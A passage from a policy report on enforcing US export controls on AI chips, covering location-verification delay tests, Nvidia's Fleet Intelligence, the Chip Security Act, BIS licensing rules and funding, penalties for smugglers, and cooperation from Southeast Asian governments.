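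Computing the signature also takes time, which the server can't easily distinguish from travel time. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the maximum distance if signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. A slow security processor could therefore make the test useless near a border.

An attacker might also take over the test servers and report false times. IAPS cites a study in which controlling a third of the servers shifted a computer's apparent position by about 700 km. Keeping the servers outside China and running only the test on them would be safer.

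### Why combine the methods?

Avellar and Grunewald do not expect any single method to stop a determined smuggler. They suggest running delay tests continuously, using video to follow up suspicious results, and making visits in the most serious cases. A company hiding missing chips would then have to keep its false account consistent across several kinds of check.

For example, a dummy server with a convincing label might fool an inspector, but it can't sign a random number. Someone with a copied key could sign the number, but an inspector would still find the rack empty. This protection depends on using different kinds of checks, because a second inspector who reads the same labels adds little assurance.

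*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious. It recommends delay tests, with physical inspections to investigate leads, and considers both video inspections and mailing chips to an inspector less robust than delay tests. It describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and says the shortcomings of location verification have received too little attention.

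CSET also wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. Otherwise the duty to report would pass to whoever bought the chip last, and a smuggler has no reason to report honestly.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, already does some of this. Nvidia officially presented it as a way for large cloud companies to manage their chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. The software reports on the chips' condition and uses cryptography to check their integrity. It estimates their location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

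Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software was optional at first. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require the software at non-US "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that the software was free and covered more than 100,000 chips. Even if all those chips were B200s, they would make up only about 1% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

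Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region would have to join Nvidia's monitoring programme to become official partners. This requirement gives Nvidia some power over companies that need its chips. A company like Megaspeed would find it harder to explain a gap of 50,000 chips if each chip had to report regularly.

But many smugglers don't run a cloud company. A rule for neoclouds would miss an estate agent in Florida who buys servers through a supplier and a reseller with a false customer in Thailand, unless Nvidia also tracked chips that never appeared in a customer's system.

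Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it would be checking its own customers. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the test servers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and offered to share information with the government (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of checking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version unanimously in March 2026. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the original bill would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

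Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, allow reliable checks for illegal diversion. Besides a delay test, the options include inspections and statements by the company that has the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

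Some of these options are much stronger than others. Tommy Shad English allegedly signed two certificates saying that his servers would not go to China, so another signed statement would hardly have stopped him. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or unannounced. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the point is sound, because an owner who knows the date of an inspection can prepare what the inspectors will see.

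The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking, though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not confirm this. But it already gives its customers software, Fleet Intelligence, that uses a delay test, which makes Foster's account easy to believe and makes it harder to argue that such a test is infeasible.

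In early December 2026 the act was not yet law. Lawmakers were negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support improves the chances of chip measures in the final bill, but Congress could still weaken them or leave them out.

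### Security and trust

Nvidia has warned that hidden controls would make its products less secure. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Hackers might find and use either a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or a backdoor, which would give secret access to it.

In a location test, a server sends the chip a number and times the reply, without reading the customer's data or stopping the chip's work. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported that Nvidia's location software had no kill switch. But any new software can contain mistakes, so outside experts should test it before governments require it on millions of chips.

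Buyers may also worry that location checks will lead to controls that can disable their chips. IAPS says its proposal would let owners prove where their chips are without allowing invasive monitoring, but it also discusses chips that might one day slow down or stop working if their location is in doubt. A foreign government might hesitate to build hospitals' or banks' computer systems on chips that Washington could later switch off. A law limiting the required software to checking identity and location would ease this concern.

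Privacy is less of a problem for the basic test, which reveals only that a chip is within a few hundred or a thousand kilometres of a server. The buyer has already told the seller more than that. Fleet Intelligence collects more, including information about the chips' health, but Nvidia has made it open source, so customers can examine the code.

Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to Vietnam Star. China has an interest in chips that nobody can trace, but some of the security concerns may still be valid. Whatever its motive, the warning could discourage buyers in other countries.

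Honest buyers could benefit from location checks, which IAPS expects to reduce the need for bans on whole countries. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at an American hardware company that sells in Malaysia, told Martin that the new licence rules imposed more compliance requirements on customers who had already passed proper checks. He did not yet know whether business would slow, but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval.

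### Scale, use and older chips

An article in Tech Policy Press argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers in complicated networks. The test messages themselves would be a small burden, since 10 million chips each taking one test a day would average about 116 tests a second.

Following up the failures would take much more work. If a million chips were tested and 2% of those in their declared locations failed, investigators would have about 20,000 cases to explain. Many of these chips would share a building and a bad connection, so investigators might have only a few dozen data centres to check. BIS has few people even for that. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which supports tracking AI chips, similarly treats developing the location software as a well-defined technical task but enforcing export controls as an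 open-ended problem.

Tech Policy Press is more convincing when it says that a chip's location reveals little about its use. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A delay test would have detected no problem when Chinese engineers rented servers in Malaysia and supplied them with data on hard drives.

For rented chips, Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of how much computing each customer uses:

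total calculations = peak speed per chip × share of peak speed used × time × number of chips

A customer that ran 1,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% of their peak speed would perform about 10²⁴ calculations. An auditor could compare that total with bills and electricity use. But a customer could divide its work among several cloud companies, which would then have to share information to see the total.

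Chips already sold are the hardest to bring into any such system. Nvidia could probably add a location test to many of them through a software update, since they already have the necessary security hardware. A legitimate owner might install the update to keep buying from Nvidia. Someone with smuggled chips in Shenzhen would not, and if the test cannot disable a chip, the old software will keep working. Location checks could therefore make further smuggling harder, but they would not recover the roughly 660,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved by the end of 2025.

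## How should AI chip controls be written and enforced?

Location checks can show that a chip is missing, but rules are still needed on who may buy chips, who is responsible for them, and what happens to people who divert them. Governments have tried several such rules against Russia's suppliers since 2022. Some measures that failed for cheap parts may work for AI chips, because officials have far fewer buyers and shipments to watch.

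### Buyers, affiliates or whole countries?

BIS can restrict particular companies, the companies they own, or nearly everyone in a country that smugglers use.

| Restriction | Who needs a licence | How smugglers can avoid it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named buyers | Companies on the Entity List | Register a new company | In force |
| Affiliates | Companies that listed ones own by half or more | Put the shares in another name | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
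| Transit countries | Most buyers in five countries | Use a sixth country or an American parent company | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The Entity List causes the least trouble for lawful buyers, but the traders supplying Russia showed how easily a listed company can be replaced. BIS tried to fix part of this problem with its affiliates rule, published on 30 September 2025. The rule extends the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, including subsidiaries that BIS never named.

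After about six weeks, the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended its rule expanding end-user controls for affiliates for a year. In November 2026, the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension by two months. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the United States and China.

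Even if the affiliates rule were in force, it would miss many shell companies. If one unlisted person owns two trading companies and BIS lists the first, the second can keep buying because it is not a subsidiary of the first. Sinno's reserve companies in Hong Kong may have had this structure. Sellers would also have to find out who owns each customer, which is hard in Hong Kong because the city keeps that information from the public.

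The affiliates rule would add little to the controls on AI chips, because since 2023 sellers have needed a licence to sell them to any buyer with a parent company in China, whether or not BIS has listed the parent. The rule matters more for ordinary chips and other goods that an unlisted Chinese company can still buy freely.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

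Under such a rule, Super Micro would have needed BIS's approval before it shipped servers to its customer in Southeast Asia. The application might have included the same false records that prosecutors say the company's compliance team received. But BIS could have asked where the buyer would get enough electricity for $2.5 billion of servers, and compared the order with orders placed with other sellers.

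This approach suits AI chips much better than missile parts, because BIS could plausibly review a few thousand large server orders a year but not every shipment of microcontrollers to Turkey.

Smugglers will look for other countries to ship through, as Russian buyers did when they began using a Moroccan port within nine months of the invasion. C4ADS has already traced restricted chips through India, which is not one of the five. The power to add countries helps only if the commerce secretary uses it quickly.

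The exemption for American companies is another weak point. Janford Realtor was a Florida company, and the Serniya network bought parts for Russia through shell companies in New York. A smuggler could set up an American parent for a Malaysian buyer and claim the exemption. A New York mailing address wouldn't make the parent's headquarters American, but someone would have to check where the headquarters really was. Exempting buyers who let BIS verify where their chips are would be safer than exempting them by nationality.

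It would also be fairer. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warned that the rule could raise data centre costs and give American cloud companies an advantage over other operators in Thailand, which may have done nothing wrong. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors in four months of 2025, about twice the whole unexplained gap in its server trade with China over two years. Even if that entire gap was illegal trade, most of the trade that now needs a licence was probably lawful.

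### Who must know where the chips go?

American export rules define knowledge broadly. A seller can be liable if it was aware that a violation was highly probable, and investigators can infer that awareness if the seller deliberately avoided learning the facts. Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with the unexplained gap in its inventory, have made this definition politically important.

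In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, Huang said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. He added that he had not thought Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating. Under questioning, he accepted that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading investors and the public about diversion, which he denied.

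Huang's statement is about what Nvidia believed, and it could be true whether Nvidia had checked its customers thoroughly or asked them very little. It would be more useful to know what Nvidia's staff had seen, and when.

According to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce departments, described in the NBC News report *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026), Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Huang told senators that inspections had prompted the decision, because Megaspeed seemed not to want Nvidia "to look at some of the boxes".

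The dates fit Huang's account, but they are also consistent with the company acting once it knew the government was investigating. If Commerce Department investigators already distrusted Megaspeed in 2024, Nvidia may have gone on supplying it without a warning from them. Investigators sometimes have good reason not to warn a supplier, since the warning could reach the suspect or spoil a criminal case. Still, when BIS gave four chipmakers customs data about the Russian trade, all four found suspicious companies among their distributors' customers.

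On 17 November 2026, 15 national security and AI policy experts asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling after it received evidence of diversion, or had "deliberately blinded itself to export control violations". That wording closely follows the legal definition of knowledge. The signatories included a former CIA inspector general and a former Biden administration official who specialised in chips. They argued that repeated smuggling cases justify a closer look, but their letter doesn't establish what Nvidia knew. NBC's source said Nvidia was not the target of any existing national security investigation.

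Dent wrote in October that American officials had also reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's customer checks. Nvidia has since created a board committee on national security and export controls, and appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence. These posts make particular people responsible for catching smugglers. But Nvidia earns money from each sale, so its internal oversight can't replace an outside check.

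Nvidia can fairly object that it doesn't control every resale, but the objection is weaker than when Texas Instruments and its competitors made it about Russia. Each AI chip has a serial number, and a large order is valuable enough to justify an in-person check. Still, server builders and distributors sell many of Nvidia's chips, and even a careful maker may never hear of a buyer three sales later.

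It would be sensible to make each seller responsible for checking its own customer and have BIS follow the whole chain through a register of serial numbers. Huang told the senators that Nvidia was willing to share information, but a legal duty to share it would also cover companies that are less willing.

### What would deter smugglers?

The maximum civil fine for an export violation is about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal offenders can go to prison for up to 20 years. Whether these penalties deter anyone depends on how much smugglers earn and how often they get caught.

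Suppose a smuggler buys $100 of servers, loses the whole profit if caught, and then pays a fine of $200. The trade stops paying when:

chance of being caught > mark-up ÷ (mark-up + 2)

Epoch AI found mark-ups of 28% and 106% in two smuggling deals. With the maximum fine, the first deal would lose money on average if the chance of being caught exceeded 12% (0.28 ÷ 2.28), and the second if it exceeded 35% (1.06 ÷ 3.06). Epoch AI's middle guess is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, which would make the first deal unprofitable on average but leave the second profitable.

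The real deterrent is weaker than this. Epoch AI counts a scheme as detected when it becomes public, but many public cases never end in a fine. One defendant in the Super Micro case is at large in Taiwan, and a shell company may have no money by the time anyone finds it. The California prison sentence of a year and a day also suggests courts may impose far less than the maximum. But seizures are especially valuable, because losing the servers can cost a smuggler more than the expected profit.

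Large companies have more to lose. BIS's head told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the agency's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The testimony singled out settlements with Applied Materials ($252 million), Cadence ($95 million) and Bosch ($36 million). Other companies of that size will have noticed. But the cases concerned chipmaking equipment, design software, and microelectronics and automotive software, so they are weak evidence of how well fines deter people who smuggle AI servers.

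Raising the chance of catching smugglers may deter smuggling more than raising fines, and insiders can help by reporting it. A scheme with dummy servers needs warehouse workers, drivers and office staff, any of whom might report it. In the Russian trade, an informant gave Texas Instruments photographs of boxes said to be going to Russia and named the companies involved.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, as Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced it in April 2025, would have BIS pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. For a fine as large as Applied Materials', the reward would be $25 million to $76 million, which would change a logistics clerk's life and might tempt even a well-paid broker.

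But a share of a fine is worth nothing if BIS can't collect the fine. Rewards would therefore appeal less to employees of Hong Kong shell companies, who would take a serious risk for money that might never arrive, than to employees of large American manufacturers, who could expect to be paid. BIS could reduce this bias by also paying a share of the value of any servers that officers seize. Rewards would bring in false and trivial tips too, and BIS already has trouble following up its leads.

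### Does BIS have enough people?

Kessler told Congress that enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle". Until recently, the White House was cutting their funding. In March 2025 it withheld $20 million, or 10.5% of the agency's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. That implies a total budget of about $190 million.

Congress and the administration then moved to increase BIS's funding. President Trump signed the law funding the agency for fiscal 2026 on 23 January, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The law added roughly $44 million to BIS's budget, bringing it to $235 million (Mondaq, *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*). BIS asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

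Most of the new money would go to enforcement:

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

Mondaq describes all 1,077 positions as new, but that number is almost certainly the planned total. Kessler's testimony implies about 400 new positions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 enforcement agents, 57 people to develop leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers.

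A bill that the Senate Appropriations Committee released on 12 November 2026 includes $414.2 million for BIS, according to the committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is 92% of the request. In early December, however, Congress had still not passed a full-year budget for the agency, which was operating under a stopgap law that ran until 11 December (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026). Stopgap laws usually hold agencies near the previous year's spending, so BIS could not count on the larger budget when it hired.

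The whole funding request for enforcement is about 4% of what the chips smuggled in 2025 would have cost, which Epoch AI estimates at $7 billion or more. Twenty-five officials abroad also have to cover every kind of controlled export in every country, including checks on goods that might go to Russia.

More money alone won't fix BIS, though. Its funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. About 60% of the extra funding over those years came in fiscal 2022 and 2023, partly for the controls on Russia, yet BIS still couldn't keep up with new shell companies. GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last attempted an agency-wide one in 2016. If BIS more than doubles its enforcement staff without such a plan, it may hire the wrong specialists or put them in the wrong countries.

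Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued in April that new agents would pay for themselves in fines (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* cites his estimate that an agent brings in three to ten times what they cost. That average probably depends heavily on a few very large settlements, and extra agents may not find many more cases like them. A revenue target could also push agents towards rich manufacturers and away from shell companies that can't pay. It could tempt them to neglect work such as seizing a shipment in Kuala Lumpur, which keeps chips out of China but may raise no revenue.

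Another gap, according to Sheppard Mullin's lawyers, is that the request concentrates on enforcement and does little to speed up licensing, although BIS now has to process applications for five more countries. Kessler's plan gives the export administration unit 38 engineers and technical experts, who would support enforcement as well as decide licences. If reviews take months, the delay will hurt honest data centre operators, and BIS will come under pressure to approve orders without examining them properly.

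### Will Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan help?

Members of the coalition against Russia wrote the controls into their national laws. A Japanese or German exporter that sold listed chips to Russia broke its own country's rules, and its government could prosecute it. The United States has no comparable coalition for AI chips. It applies American law to chips abroad and relies on voluntary help from other governments.

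Singapore shows the limits of this arrangement. Tan See Leng, a minister, told parliament in February 2025 that Singapore was not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Hong Kong's chief executive had taken a similar position on sanctions against Russia, but Singapore has been much more cooperative. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment. In June 2025 its police joined American investigators to inspect Megaspeed's facilities.

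Prosecutors can use fraud law when a buyer lies to a supplier, but it is less useful when the supplier is part of the scheme, because nobody has been deceived. A national export rule would cover both cases.

Malaysia has moved closer to such a rule. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export or transship high-performance US-origin AI chips, or to send them through the country. Its officers seized mislabelled servers twice in 2026, which shows some willingness to act, but two seizures would do little to reduce a trade worth billions.

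Taiwan belongs to the coalition against Russia and has the most influence over supply, because TSMC makes the chips and many server builders operate there. But by the time its prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, 74 of the servers in the case had allegedly entered China. Checking orders before servers leave a Taiwanese factory would be more effective than prosecuting exporters afterwards.

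All three governments have done more against chip smuggling than Hong Kong has done against the Russian trade. They want American chips and investment, but they also trade heavily with China and have little to gain from presenting themselves as enforcers of American policy.

In the November rule, BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict their imports, tighten their licence requirements or downgrade their status in the American export control system. India's trade with Russia suggests that a direct threat can work when the target has a lot to lose, but the threat in that case was aimed at banks. A threat against Malaysia's whole technology sector would also hurt companies that follow the rules. Governments may respond to threats by hiding the evidence. Kazakhstan has stopped publishing the figures that once revealed its exports to Russia. If Malaysia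 stopped publishing its trade data, outsiders would lose one of the few ways to check how many AI servers reach China.

The coalition against Russia offers a better model. In 2022 the United States exempted partners from parts of its Russia rules if they adopted similar ones. It could likewise lift the licence requirement for Malaysia or Singapore if the country controlled re-exports itself and shared its shipment records. Governments would then have a reason to catch smugglers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported in November that Singapore was reviewing the American rule, so there may still be room to negotiate.

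### The cost of changing the rules

Russia's imports of priority goods were about $2.1 billion above normal in the last quarter of 2021, before the main controls existed. Giving buyers advance notice of a new rule is even riskier for AI chips, because servers they stockpile before the deadline keep working for years.

BIS seems to have taken this into account in November, when it released the remote access rule only days before it took effect and invited comments afterwards. Even so, people expected the rule. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) calls it "long-awaited", and Chinese companies had been hurrying to rent more capacity before it came out.

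Sudden changes also hurt people who relied on the old rules. BIS advised in 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing power over the internet, and repeated that advice in 2014. Data centre operators invested on that basis. The new rule gives them 90 days to get a licence if they want to keep serving large Chinese customers. It also contains what Morrison Foerster calls "contestable assertions" about whether some of their earlier arrangements were legal, so a company may face an investigation over business it thought BIS allowed.

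A defendant accused of smuggling can more easily deny knowing that a sale was illegal if officials can't agree on what the law required. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that sellers needed a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). The article reports that a gap in the rules may have let such subsidiaries buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence, but Trump administration officials disputed that any gap had existed. Morrison Foerster also describes confusion after BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule without repealing it.

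The affiliates rule is clearly written, but listed companies have had more than a year to rearrange their ownership before it returns. If the government keeps postponing the rule as part of trade negotiations, sellers will have little reason to invest in ownership checks.

BIS can't freeze its rules completely. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 around the first thresholds, and BIS needed a year to catch up. It would help if BIS kept its method stable and updated the numbers at regular intervals, with each update taking effect immediately. Exporters would know what kind of rule to expect, and buyers would have less chance to time their orders around a particular date. Who writes the rules may also matter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the November rule to the Treasury and the National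 Security Council, although BIS has to explain it to exporters and enforce it.

### Do licensed H200s make smuggling harder to police?

When the United States refused nearly all licences for H200s, an investigator who found one in a Shenzhen data centre could be fairly sure it was smuggled. Now it might have arrived legally, and the investigator needs its serial number and the licence records to find out. A buyer with 1,000 licensed chips could also install 500 smuggled ones alongside them.

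BIS could record the serial number of every licensed chip, which would show whether a chip that turned up on the resale market was contraband. The chips already have to pass through the United States, where a laboratory tests samples from each shipment, so recording the numbers would add little work. The records wouldn't help investigators who can't get into a Chinese data centre.

Licensed sales could also reduce smuggling by offering buyers a cheaper source. The US government takes 25% of the proceeds. If Nvidia raised its price enough to keep the same revenue, a Chinese buyer would pay about a third more than usual (1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33). That is close to the lower mark-up in the two deals Epoch AI describes and far below the higher one. Many buyers would probably prefer a legal chip with a warranty at that price.

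This has hardly been tested so far, because China restricted imports, few licensed H200s arrived, and Nvidia reportedly stopped selling them. Smugglers also carry B300s, which licensed H200s cannot fully replace. Even so, the change has probably made prosecutions harder to justify to a jury, as in the Texas case.

### The case for looser controls

Huang told the Senate that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. On this view, refusing a sale can do lasting damage, because the customer may learn to use a competitor's chips and never return. Huang also said that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers, so the argument is for selling China some chips while keeping some limits.

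Nvidia has a strong financial interest in that argument, but it has some merit for transit countries. A Thai operator that waits months for an American licence might choose Huawei. That risk is limited because Huawei currently can't make enough chips for its Chinese customers, and faster licensing would reduce it further. The argument is weaker for China because its government was committed to building its own chip industry long before the AI chip controls.

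Military use is another point of disagreement. Warren questioned how Nvidia had described the risk in its licence applications, and Huang defended Nvidia's position that China's armed forces were unlikely to depend on American technology. But the armed forces might well avoid depending on American technology and still use it when they can get it. C4ADS found that most of the Chinese institutions buying restricted chips in its sample had ties to the government and the defence industry.

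The Chinese foreign ministry said the November rule broke an understanding between the two governments and disrupted global supply chains. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited for years (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

Relaxed controls would still have to be enforced. The January 2026 rule caps sales of each product to China at half the volume sold to American customers. If smugglers can bring in the same number again through Malaysia, the cap would do little to limit China's supply. Even people who favour generous legal sales therefore need BIS to know how many chips reach China by other routes.
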